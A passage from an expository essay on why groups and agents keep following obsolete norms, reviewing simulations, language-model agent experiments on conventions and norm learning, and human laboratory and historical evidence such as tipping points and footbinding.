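In the earlier example, the break-even interval rises from 2,510 decisions to 5,010 if monitoring takes half as much effort as deliberating. If monitoring takes as much effort as deliberating, routine is never worthwhile, however rarely conditions change.

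The designers did measure a different benefit of internalization in the 2010 simulations, where populations with more internalizers inflicted fewer punishments. Each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 4, so a group that punishes less keeps more of its earnings. Part of this benefit again comes from having fewer strategic agents to punish.

### Exceptions for emergencies

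An agent can set a norm aside on one occasion without dropping it. In the 2015 version, *urgent events*, such as an approaching ambulance, can override a norm. Each urgent event has its own salience, which the agent compares with the salience of the norm that usually applies, and it acts on whichever is higher. In the market, an urgent request can lead a provider to share a service even though it can no longer guarantee high quality. The agent returns to its routine afterwards.

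This could remove the lag for changes that someone has foreseen. A driver with such an override would move off as soon as the police officer waved, without first watching dozens of other drivers run the light. But the designers set the salience of each event in advance, which they call a shortcut, and the override works only if the event comes with a clear signal, such as a siren. A light stuck on red gives no such signal. The scale is also a problem, because an agent internalizes a norm at a salience of 1, the maximum, so an event on the same scale cannot exceed it until the norm has weakened. The program presumably gives urgent events priority in some other way.

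Exceptions also lower the norm's salience for onlookers, who treat an emergency as an unpunished violation. The designers found that internalizers can handle emergencies only if these are rare. If they become frequent, the agents begin to deliberate about the norm again. Frequent exceptions can weaken a useful norm, since people who see many ambulances pass red lights may start to take the lights less seriously. They can also help agents drop an obsolete norm, because they supply the unpunished violations that agents following the norm by routine would never commit themselves. With the 2010 weights, however, violations would have to make up more than a third of the behaviour an agent observes before the norm began to fade.

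## Learning agents and language-model agents after conditions change

EMIL-I-A adopts and drops norms at thresholds its designers set by hand. Agents that learn norms from their payoffs have no such thresholds, so their adaptation lag depends on how they store and update what they have learned. In one traffic simulation, a population of learning drivers took about a quarter as long to reverse a norm as it had taken to form it.

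### A traffic norm that reversed faster than it formed

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) simulates a junction where two drivers sometimes head for the same spot at the same time. Each then either goes or stops. If both go, they crash and get −6 each. If only one goes, it gets 5. A driver that stops gets less the longer it has waited, from −1 after one tick of the simulation's clock to about −3.3 after three and −6, the same as for a crash, after six or more.

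For each situation, a driver keeps separate estimates of the value of going and the value of stopping. After an encounter, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with 80% of the old value plus 20% of the payoff it got. It chooses at random with a probability that starts at 100% and falls to about 8% once the situation has come up 50 times. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher estimate. Drivers leave the simulation after crossing the junction, and they pass their experience on to newcomers travelling in the same direction.

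Drivers on the east–west road learned to stop for those on the north–south road, which had 30% more traffic, and this kept the average delay low. The norm took about 25,000 ticks to form. At tick 44,000, Mashayekhi and colleagues made the east–west road the busier one. The norm was now obsolete because it made drivers on the busier road wait. The drivers took about 6,000 ticks to reverse it.

Mashayekhi and colleagues attribute the faster second change to the drivers already having a notion of norms. They do not test this, and the learning rule suggests a simpler explanation. Early in the simulation, all drivers often choose at random, so none can reliably learn the value of going or stopping. If new drivers inherit the later, lower rate of random choices along with the value estimates, this phase does not recur when the traffic reverses. Running the simulation with few random choices from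 the start would show how much of the 25,000 ticks the early random phase accounts for.

A careful driver would have kept following the norm, because no driver gains by breaking it alone. An east–west driver that goes while the north–south drivers also go gets −6, and stopping never yields less than that. The simulated drivers probably abandoned the norm because they only compare stored estimates. Longer queues lower the estimate for stopping until going has the higher estimate, even though it leads to a crash. North–south drivers then learn from the crashes to stop. A driver that values going at 5 and crashes four times in a row ends up valuing it at about −1.5, which is worse than waiting for one tick. The imitators in Weidenholzer's survey also reached a better convention by ignoring the risk of a mismatch, but here the change presumably caused some collisions.

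Under this rule, only about 11% of an old estimate remains after ten encounters, no matter how long it had been stable, so the lag should not grow with the length of the preceding stable period. The lag is still long compared with a driver's time at the junction. A driver that never has to wait crosses in about 19 ticks, so 6,000 ticks correspond to roughly 300 drivers travelling one after another. No driver is present for the whole change, and without inheritance each would have to learn from scratch.

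The drivers can also learn to make exceptions to a norm. In a separate run, a driver with priority received a penalty, which Mashayekhi and colleagues call guilt, if it made the other driver wait when waiting was much worse for that driver. Drivers learned to give way in such cases, and the number of vehicles with the longest delay fell from 650 to 425. But they took about 11,000 ticks to learn this, nearly twice as long as they took to reverse the norm, and they had to know how bad the wait was for the other driver.

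### How long a learner remembers

Stored experience can slow a learner's adaptation even when the learner registers every payoff. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares programs that learn to play Catch, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle under a falling object. Partway through, the experimenters reversed the effect of the player's actions. One program, a deep Q-network (DQN), stores past experiences and keeps learning from them. With its original store, it did worse than another program, Disco, by 0.516 on a measure covering the whole period after the reversal. When the experimenters emptied the store at the reversal, the DQN did better than Disco by 0.315. Much of its lag was therefore due to outdated experience, but emptying the store at the right moment requires knowing that conditions have changed.

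Agents that reason about evidence can have a similar problem. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulate agents that harvest apples beside a river that someone has to keep clean. Each agent assumes that all the others follow the same norms and infers those norms from their behavior. It uses Bayes' rule, which makes a norm more probable whenever others act as they would if they followed it. A newcomer learned most of the group's norms within 300 steps, while trial-and-error learning methods need millions.

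The model treats norms as fixed, so evidence for them keeps accumulating. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that a norm is in force, and each act of compliance it sees is twice as likely if it is. After 30 such acts, the odds in favour of the norm are about a billion to one, and the agent needs 30 equally strong observations against it to return to even odds. After 300 acts, it needs 300 such observations. The lag therefore grows the longer conditions stay stable, so routine is less beneficial than the break-even calculation suggests. The experienced agents in the simulation are even more rigid because they give their norms a probability of exactly 1, which no evidence can lower under Bayes' rule.

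Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose that agents follow learned rules in familiar situations and revise them in new ones, since working out the ideal norm every time takes too much effort. Their experiments do not test this, because conditions stay the same throughout.

### Dislodging a convention among 1,000 agents

Adding agents that refuse to follow a convention can end it. Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, measured how many such agents are needed. Their 1,000 agents use *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value, adjusts it towards the payoff whenever it takes that action, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The agents choose among ten actions, and two neighbours gain if they choose the same one and lose if they don't. After 5,000 steps, when a convention had settled, Marchant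 and colleagues replaced some of its best-connected followers with agents that always chose the second most popular action.

On a random network, 50 stubborn agents reduced the number of agents following the old convention, but that number then held steady. With 100, the alternative overtook the old convention and replaced it. On a scale-free network, 40 were enough because the best-connected agents each influence a large group. Forty were also enough on a small-world network, which has tight clusters joined by a few long-distance links, but the old convention collapsed completely only with 70 or more.

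The stubborn agents also had to stay long enough for the change to last. When 40 of them left the scale-free network after 500 steps, the old convention quickly recovered. When they left after 1,000 steps, the change was permanent. The small-world network took 1,500 steps, probably because agents in each cluster keep each other following the old convention. Adding more stubborn agents shortened the required time enough to reduce the total effort, measured as agents multiplied by steps.

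Marchant and colleagues also tried agents that disrupted the convention without agreeing on a replacement. This took more agents, and on a small-world network 100 were too few but 200 succeeded. A new convention then formed by itself and differed from run to run. It stayed several hundred members smaller if the disruptive agents remained.

A share of 4% is small compared with the critical masses of De and colleagues, in whose game half the population would have to switch if the two norms were equally good and anyone could meet anyone. But the stubborn agents never switch back, so they keep reducing their neighbours' payoff from the old convention, and those neighbours then influence others. The stubborn agents' positions also matter, since placing them at random worked less well.

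These numbers measure how firmly a convention holds, not an adaptation lag. All ten conventions have the same payoff, so none is obsolete. The agents also try a random action a quarter of the time, so none of them follows the convention entirely by routine. Agents that experimented less would probably keep the convention longer, and a replacement with a higher payoff would probably need fewer stubborn supporters.

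### Rules with no direct use

Some norms are useless from the beginning, such as a dress code that requires a tie. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them "silly rules", a term from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) and Köster and colleagues (2022). Such rules can still support coordination and enforcement. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, the information these rules provide can help keep a whole system of norms stable.

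A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose an agent sees somebody break an important norm once in 500 decisions, and concludes that enforcement has lapsed after seeing four violations go unpunished. This takes about 2,000 decisions. If the same people also enforce a useless rule that somebody breaks once in 50 decisions, the agent sees four violations across both rules after about 180. Suppose also that the agent loses 1 point per decision by relying on an unenforced norm and 0.1 points per decision by following the useless rule. The useless rule is then worthwhile if enforcement lapses at least once in about 18,000 decisions.

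The agent learns only whether people still enforce norms, not whether the norms are still useful. If a norm becomes obsolete but people keep enforcing it, the useless rule makes the old order look as if it still works. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, so it can presumably stabilise an obsolete one too.

Useless norms can also arise by accident. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, a newcomer to a group with five norms became confident of many more, and only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. For example, it wrongly believed in a ban on moving while the river was more than 55% polluted. Nobody ever did this because regular cleaning kept pollution below that level. When the agents started with no norms, they settled on a set that included many useless ones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this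 happened because the agents are built to be reluctant to break any norm they believe in.

The same agents forgot useful norms. As newcomers replaced agents that died, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, because newcomers seldom saw anyone perform them. A norm's survival therefore depended more on how often agents saw others follow it than on how useful it was.

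### Conventions among language models

A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers use one as an agent by describing a situation to it and treating its reply as an action. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had populations of these agents play the naming game, in which two agents at a time choose names and succeed if the names match. The populations formed conventions, and committed minorities could overturn them. Critics objected that the models might just be reproducing patterns from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how model populations behave in a well-established experiment, not to show that conventions arise under any conditions.

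Later results give the critics some support. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents running on any of five models matched in all of their first 20 interactions, always choosing the first name on a list of ten. When each agent got the list in a different order, agreement took longer, but they all still settled on the same name. The models evidently share a preference for that name, so part of the convention exists before the agents interact.

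The experimenters then tried to overturn conventions that all 24 agents followed. In one run, six committed agents, or 25% of the population, completely replaced the convention within 162 interactions. A 20% minority was enough with two models, while five models required 30% or more, and with two others every minority the experimenters tried failed. A strong shared preference for the established name might explain such resistance, but the experiment does not establish whether it does.

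*Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that how hard it is to change a convention also depends on which alternatives are available. Briefly promoting a third convention can help a small minority switch the population, but promoting it at the wrong time can entrench a convention that nobody intended. The size of the minority needed also depends on the model, so a population that moves to a newer model might suddenly become easier to tip.

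Exchanging messages made language-model agents more consistent in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Pairs that could communicate chose the same one of two actions 18 to 23 percentage points more often than pairs that could not, and each agent earned between 0.4 and 1.0 points more per round. The payoffs stayed the same. If they had changed, messages might have helped the pairs switch together or prolonged the old pattern.

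### Weights, prompt and history

A language-model agent can hold an outdated rule in three places. Its *weights* are the numbers learned in training, and changing them requires more training. Its *prompt* contains the task instructions, which someone can rewrite in a minute. Its *interaction history* is a record of earlier rounds that the agent receives with each new request. Someone can delete it, or new events can outweigh the old ones.

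Practice on one task changes a language model's weights in ways that can affect how it learns another. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers rewarded copies of a model for a certain sequence of answers, kept only the weights, and then trained the copies on a new task with new answer symbols. They compared each copy with a twin whose rewards had not depended on its own answers, and the two learned the new task differently.

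Training with rewards can remove a norm from a model's weights only if the model sometimes breaks it, because otherwise the trainer has no alternative behavior to reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines small models trained on 9 million puzzle games from a player that weighs prior knowledge against new evidence. At first, the models switched after a failure about as often as that player would. Further training with rewards can reinforce a well-timed switch, but only if the model already makes it occasionally. For example, if a model tries the better action once in 10,000 attempts, a trainer who collects 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

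The clearest case of agents sticking to a norm from their prompt is in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). The agents share a lake and decide how much to fish. Some start with an altruistic norm in their prompt, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one. When fish multiplied quickly, groups of smaller models with altruistic norms sometimes caught so little that a member starved. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the agents sticking to their initial norm. Lock-in is an unlikely cause, because the agents voted on a group norm in every round and could have raised the limit together.

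The prompt mattered less for larger models. Groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds in this lake whichever norm they started with, and GPT-4o hardly changed its proposals for how much to fish. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its proposals early and often lasted all 50 rounds. The caution of the first two models probably comes from their weights, so a new prompt might not have helped them much. Gupta and colleagues ran each condition only ten times. The lake never changed during a run, so the altruistic norm was unsuitable from the start and did not become obsolete.

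*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separates the effect of history from the other two. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups divide points among one another for ten rounds. Each agent then divides ten points among itself, another member of its own group and a member of the other group. Every decision is a separate request, so Chen can attach, remove or rewrite the log of earlier rounds. Without a log, the group names alone made the models favour their own group by about 2 points. Attaching the log increased this favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

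When everyone in the log shared equally, the favouritism nearly disappeared, and when the agent's own group favoured the other group in the log, all 15 models also favoured the other group. GPT-6 Astra shared equally in almost every live game, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a log in which both groups had favoured themselves. A different history can therefore immediately change how these models behave, without retraining or new instructions.

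In one of Chen's experiments, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along with it. GPT-4.1 then rated its attachment to the group at −2.5 on a scale from −6 to 6. Fifteen neutral rounds barely changed the rating, which rose only to −2.1. It rose to 0.3 when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits. An apology or the return of the points helped less. Model agents might likewise drop an old norm sooner if they saw their group reject it than if the norm stopped coming up, but this is only a guess, because the experiment measured attachment to a group rather than adherence to a norm.

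### Rules that change without notice

Language models have done well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a standard psychological test of adaptation. A participant matches cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each match is correct. After enough correct matches, the rule changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that the models it tested typically responded more strongly than people to both correct and incorrect feedback, which suggests that they adapted faster.

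Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, did worse on a simpler task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), it chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid out more often until the experimenters reversed the rewards at trial 50. Centaur then moved away from the old option only weakly, and in some runs it didn't move away at all. The randomness of the rewards may explain part of the difference between the two results. A card-sorter who hears "incorrect" after a series of correct matches can be fairly sure that the rule has changed. A missed payout is weaker evidence of a change, because an option that pays out 80% of the time still fails about once in five tries.

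Neither test involves a norm, since nobody else expects the participant to sort cards by colour. Both also call for the best answer on every trial, so they measure how well a model deliberates when the task requires it, not whether it would start deliberating unprompted after a long period in which the usual answer had been right.

### Norms that nobody enforces

Some models follow a rule even when breaking it has no penalty. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), when there was no fine, GPT-OSS-120B complied with a regulation in 96% of cases and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 100%. With a small fine, Qwen's compliance fell to 84%, and to 52% if it had also learned that a peer had escaped the fine. Perhaps the fine led it to weigh costs and benefits it would otherwise have ignored. With only 25 runs per condition, the fall to 84% could be due to chance, but the fall to 52% is harder to explain that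 way.

A model's compliance with a regulation that carries no fine fits the definition of internalization. It isn't evidence of an adaptation lag, because the regulation may still serve its purpose and the model may have compared the options before complying.

Li and colleagues' NormGym test shows more directly why a model might miss the end of a norm. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where six to ten agents follow a hidden rule, such as which door to use. When someone breaks the rule, everyone can see the sanction. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks there without breaking the rule. The best language model managed this in 55.3% of cases. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from watching others follow the rule or be sanctioned.

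The rule in NormGym never changes, so the test does not measure how long agents take to adapt to a change. But an agent that learns only from its own sanctions cannot discover that a norm has lapsed as long as it keeps complying. It would have to notice others breaking the norm unpunished, and these models use that evidence poorly. EMIL-I-A, by contrast, counts every unpunished violation it observes.

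Models may also pick up useless behaviour along with a norm. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer could see the other agents' answers to difficult questions only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. The other agents also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer copied these habits too, and did so more often the better it followed the real norm. It kept copying them even when the experimenters penalised unnecessary imitation. Children also copy pointless actions, but according to Wynn and colleagues they do it less when it has a downside for them. An agent that cannot tell norms from unenforced habits will have trouble noticing when a norm is no longer enforced.

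### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows what share of a delay in adapting comes from routine compliance, and nobody seems to have published one that does. The studies of conventions leave the payoffs unchanged, the reversal tests involve no norm, and the tests of norm learning keep the norm fixed.

Language-model agents could supply this evidence by playing the game of De and colleagues. A population would first settle on a norm worth 1.5 when the alternative is worth 1, and the experimenters would then swap the payoffs without telling the agents. With these payoffs, lock-in begins when the need for coordination reaches one third. It therefore could not explain a delay in switching norms at 0.2, but at 0.5 even careful agents would keep the old norm.

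In half of the populations, every agent would have to compare the two norms in writing before each move. In the other half, agents would answer immediately unless they asked for time to think. If the second group took longer to switch at 0.2, the difference would be the part of the lag due to routine. The amount of text the agents wrote would measure the thinking they saved, which was not reported for EMIL-I-A. Another set of populations would hear an announcement of the swap, as some drivers did in Martens's simulator, to show whether agents had missed the change or had noticed it and kept following the old norm.

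The experimenters could then look for the source of the rigidity by deleting the history at the moment of the swap in some populations, removing the old norm from the prompt in others, and comparing models that were trained on that norm with models that were not.

Researchers would need to be cautious about applying the results to people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine language models repeat a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment first run with human participants. The closest model reproduced the overall course of cooperation, but its agents differed much less from one another than people do. On a grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 for the model and 0.17 for people. A population with so little variety may lack the unusual members who would be the first to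 abandon an obsolete norm.

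## Laboratory and historical evidence on outdated norms in human groups

In the laboratory, the first people to abandon an obsolete norm tend to be those who tolerate risk and dislike conforming. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler found this in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), which studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. Each group formed a norm, and the payoffs then changed until the norm was obsolete. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they knew what each student could gain or lose by switching.

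### A norm that everyone knew was outdated

In every period, the students met in random pairs and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, and all the groups settled on it. But in each period, every student who still preferred blue had a chance of changing preference, after which she earned more from green, so eventually the whole group would have been better off with green. When two partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first to leave blue paid the most. The students knew from the start how preferences would change and how fast.

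Let *b* be what a student gains by choosing her preferred colour and *p* the largest possible penalty. The critical mass in this game is

0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

In the baseline condition, the critical mass was 43%, which means that *b* was about 14% of *p*. None of the six groups switched to green. When Andreoni and colleagues raised *b* enough to lower the critical mass to 30%, all six groups switched. When they instead lowered the penalty *p*, which reduced the critical mass to 23%, five of six groups switched.

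The lower penalty is the better clue to why the baseline groups were stuck. It reduced what a student lost by switching alone but did not make green itself more attractive, so students who had overlooked the change or chose blue out of habit had no new reason to reconsider. The baseline groups were evidently locked in by the penalty for switching alone.

A student may still switch before the critical mass is reached if she thinks that this will bring the change forward. If she expects to bring it forward by *γ* periods, she switches once a share of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *γ*)*b*/*p* has done so. She therefore goes first only if *γ* exceeds 6 in the baseline condition, or 1.5 when the critical mass is 30%. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that *γ* had a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If it follows a normal distribution, as they assume, about 1% of people would go first in the baseline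 condition and about 55% when the critical mass is 30%. This explains why every group abandoned the outdated norm after a moderate increase in the benefit.

Seven conditions started from the baseline payoffs. The table shows how many of the six groups in each switched.

| Change to the baseline | Groups that switched |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A poll of preferences in period 14 | 5 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 4 |
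| Smaller groups | 3 |
| A reward for the four people who had chosen the winning colour longest | 3 |
| Faster information about what others chose | 1 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 1 |

Each condition had only six groups. If two conditions were equally likely to produce a switch and three groups switched in total, all three would be in a given condition about one time in 11. The poll result is much harder to attribute to chance.

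Students could have worked out most of what the poll showed about preferences, since they knew that most people would prefer green by period 14. The poll probably helped because everyone could now expect the others to act. It may also have made some students think about green for the first time in a while, so the poll alone can't separate lock-in from routine. Faster information instead reduced the number of attempts to start a change, probably because students saw immediately that most others were still choosing blue.

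Students who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, especially after losing a lot through a mismatch, even though lowering it would have made switching safer. Andreoni and colleagues think the students wanted to avoid the losses of a transition. Most of the students who started a change would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded. The smaller groups had the lowest average earnings because their transitions took so long.

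The break-even calculation for routine compliance leaves out these transition losses. If each member loses 15 points to mismatches during a change of norm and then gains 1 extra point per period, the new norm must stay useful for more than 15 periods for the change to be worthwhile. Members who expect conditions to change again sooner do better to keep the obsolete norm, so their delay is not a failure to adapt.

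The experiment provides little evidence about habit. A session lasted less than 75 minutes, and the students had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they began. Few of them probably came to make their choice without thinking, as a driver does when stopping at a red light.

### When people hide what they want

People outside a laboratory rarely know how many others have changed their minds. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020), in *'Everybody's doing it'*, found clear support for the explanation that bad norms persist through *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately dislike a norm but believe that the others support it. They compared this with the explanation that bad norms persist through lock-in even when people know one another's preferences. They also found that a bad norm was more likely to persist when people's payoffs depended strongly on what others did.

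Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, ran a game in which participants chose between expressing their true preference and conforming. An initially unpopular opinion gradually gained a majority, but people could go on supporting the old one in public because they did not know that others had changed their minds too. When and how quickly public support shifted depended on how much more participants earned by conforming than by being honest.

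Martens and Fox's drivers could have seen the new sign if they had looked properly, but closer observation makes pluralistic ignorance worse. The more carefully someone watches her neighbours all following a norm, the surer she becomes that they believe in it. The simulated agent EMIL-I-A would make the same mistake, since it counts every act of compliance as evidence that the norm matters. To correct the mistake, people need to learn what others think, through a poll or a frank conversation.

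These results seem to conflict with those of Andreoni and colleagues, whose students knew how preferences were changing and still didn't switch. The strength of the pressure to conform probably accounts for part of the difference. The students also knew only that a majority was likely to prefer green at a certain point, which is weaker knowledge than seeing the votes, and weaker still than knowing that everyone else has seen them.

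### How many people it takes

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know the group's size.

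Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters joined and always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of only 6% of the other participants used the new name in the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, the share of other participants who adopted it ranged from 72% to 100%. In one pair of groups, having one more confederate was enough for the new name to succeed.

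A minority was enough partly because the confederates, like the stubborn agents of Marchant and colleagues, never switched back. People's limited memory also helped. Centola and colleagues model a participant as choosing the name that would have earned her the most with her last *M* partners, and a memory of about 12 partners fits the data well. If 25% of a population uses the new name, most of a person's 12 random partners will use it about once in 70 times. At 15%, this happens about once in 1,500 times. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to meet the new name often enough to switch too.

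The critical mass in this model increases with memory length, *M*. When 25% of people use the new name, someone who goes by her last three partners finds it in the majority about one time in six, while someone who goes by her last hundred almost never does. The critical mass still remains well below half when *M* exceeds 100. A long memory delays change much as a learning program's stored experience does, and thoughtful people can have long memories too.

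In the groups that kept the old name, participants met it in about four encounters out of five, so they earned more by using it. The new name was never better than the old one, so the experiment can't show how long people would keep using an obsolete name out of habit. Centola and colleagues say that the critical mass of 25% is not universal, and that emotional attachment to a norm could create further resistance. They also calculate that a bias in favour of the established name would raise the critical mass only slightly. Earlier estimates by others ranged from 10% of a population in a simulation of language to about 40% in research on women in leadership.

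The confederates had also agreed in advance to keep using a name that earned nothing with most partners, whereas real groups have to find members willing to do this. Andreoni and colleagues used no confederates, and in their baseline condition too few students would accept the losses of going first. Groups may therefore fail to reach a critical mass of 43% more because nobody wants to be among the first 10% to change than because 43% is a large share.

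### When a danger grows or recedes

Most norms studied in the laboratory last about an hour, but Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, followed 286 people in Spain for 30 days. In each of 28 daily rounds, participants joined a new group of six, received 100 points and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. If the pot reached 300 points, everyone kept the points they hadn't contributed. Otherwise, they risked losing them all. In one session, the probability of this loss was 0.9 for the first 14 rounds and 0.6 for the rest. The other session reversed the order.

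People responded at once when the risk rose, but more slowly when it fell. On the first day at the higher risk, they contributed an average of 52.3 points, about the same as the 51.9 points that the other session had reached after two weeks at that risk. On the first day at the lower risk, they contributed 49.3 points, compared with 46.7 in the session that had spent two weeks at that risk. Their contributions then fell by about a third of a point per day. At that rate, the difference would take about eight days to disappear.

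The norm was still useful, so this was not a lag in dropping an obsolete norm. If all six people contributed 50 points, each kept the other 50 for certain. If nobody contributed, each could expect to keep 10 points at a risk of 0.9 and 40 at a risk of 0.6. Contributing half would have become obsolete only if the risk had fallen below 0.5. Szekely and colleagues suggest testing risks that low, because people might then keep following a contribution norm that harms them.

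The lower risk did make shortfalls harder to correct. If the others have paid too little, the last member can still get the group to the target by paying more than her share. She gains by paying up to 90 points at a risk of 0.9, but only up to 60 at a risk of 0.6. Groups reached the target 75% of the time at the high risk and 48% at the low risk.

Expectations explain the slow decline better than inattention, which is unlikely because participants in the other session noticed immediately when the risk rose. On some days, participants said what they would pay under different assumptions about their group. If most of the others paid less than 50 points, they would pay 34 if the others thought this was right, but 49 if the others believed that everyone ought to pay at least 50. People who thought that others still believed in the norm therefore had a reason to keep paying after the risk had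 fallen.

Some participants may also have paid out of habit. About 37% would have paid the same amount whatever the others did or believed. This could reflect routine, a principle, or a calculation made once on the first day, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It probably understates the effect of routine, because participants were reminded to think about their norms more often than most people are. Every day they answered questions about what they expected others to do and what they thought was right.

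The difference between the two directions is also less certain than the averages suggest. The first-day gaps differed by 2.9 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero, although the later trends differed more clearly. The two sessions also differed in date as well as in the order of the risks, since one took place in June and the other in September. A weak norm still had some effect after the risk changed. Participants who started at the low risk reached the target in 67% of cases after the risk rose, compared with 82% for those who faced the high risk from the start.

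### Sudden and gradual change

*Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?* (Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger, 2024) provides some evidence that a norm's past stability affects how people respond to a change. In the experiment, members of two groups met in pairs for 100 periods and chose between actions A and B. They earned nothing if they chose the same action; otherwise, whoever chose A earned more. Within 50 periods, conventions emerged in which one group chose A and the other chose B. The experimenters then changed how unequal the payoffs were.

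Greater inequality made these conventions less stable, and the disadvantaged group was the first to deviate. A sudden increase in inequality disrupted coordination more than a gradual one. Groups that had been stable returned to coordination more easily under more unequal payoffs, while groups with a history of instability were disrupted more.

In the model of Barr and colleagues, each person expects the other group to behave as it did in the previous period. Let *λ* be the share of the other group that chose A, *h* and *l* the higher and lower payoffs, and *θ* how much the person minds being behind. She chooses A if

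(1 − *λ*)*h* ≥ *λ*(*l* − *θ*(*h* − *l*)).

Suppose 90% of the advantaged group choose A. With payoffs of 6 and 4 (invented for this example), a member of the disadvantaged group challenges the convention only if *θ* is at least 1.67. With payoffs of 8 and 2, the threshold falls to 0.19, so many more people would challenge the convention. A challenger will probably earn nothing in that period, but she prefers this to a small payoff that leaves her far behind.

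A worsening convention thus seems to survive longer if it worsens slowly. People might not notice small changes, or they might notice each one and get used to it. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It doesn't establish that stability makes people act out of habit either, because a stable past also gives them good reason to expect others to return to the convention. And the convention was not obsolete for the two groups combined, since any coordination earned them more than none.

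### Punishing people who do no harm

The groups in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment raised the penalty for mismatches even though this kept them stuck. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, found something similar when people could punish one another individually. In the standard version of their game, members of a group benefit if everyone contributes to a common fund. The researchers changed it so that contributions harmed both the contributor and the group. For example, if four people contribute 10 points each and the fund shrinks by a fifth before they share it equally, each gets back 8 and is 2 points worse off than if nobody had contributed.

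Although the sensible choice in such a game is to contribute nothing, people contributed more when they could punish one another, and their groups earned less as a result. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was available.

The punishers may be acting thoughtlessly, though people who contribute to avoid punishment are not. Contributing to a common fund usually helps others in ordinary life, and people who have internalized a rule to contribute could easily apply it to a game where contributing does harm. Bear and Rand's agents make a comparable mistake when they cooperate by intuition in a one-shot game. But the punishers could have had other motives, such as resentment of members who kept their points while others lost theirs, and the experiment can't rule these out.

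If the punishers did act by routine, their unthinking punishment kept everyone else contributing. The others would then have complied after careful thought and, if asked why, would have cited only the punishment. However, the contributions were harmful from the start, so the experiment shows how punishment can sustain a bad norm, but not how long a norm lasts after it loses its purpose.

### Footbinding and genital cutting

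Real norms can disappear quickly. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* mentions the handshake, which suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out. Anyone could stop shaking hands without waiting for others, and could explain why in a few words. Customs connected with marriage are harder to abandon, because a family that gives one up alone may put its daughter's future at risk.

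In China, families bound young girls' feet to keep them small, which caused great pain and left many women barely able to walk. The custom lasted for about a thousand years and disappeared within roughly a generation in the early twentieth century. Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains both its persistence and its sudden end by treating footbinding as a convention. Families believed a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband, so even parents who hated the custom had a reason to follow it as long as other families did.

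Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was essential because it provided husbands for the daughters.

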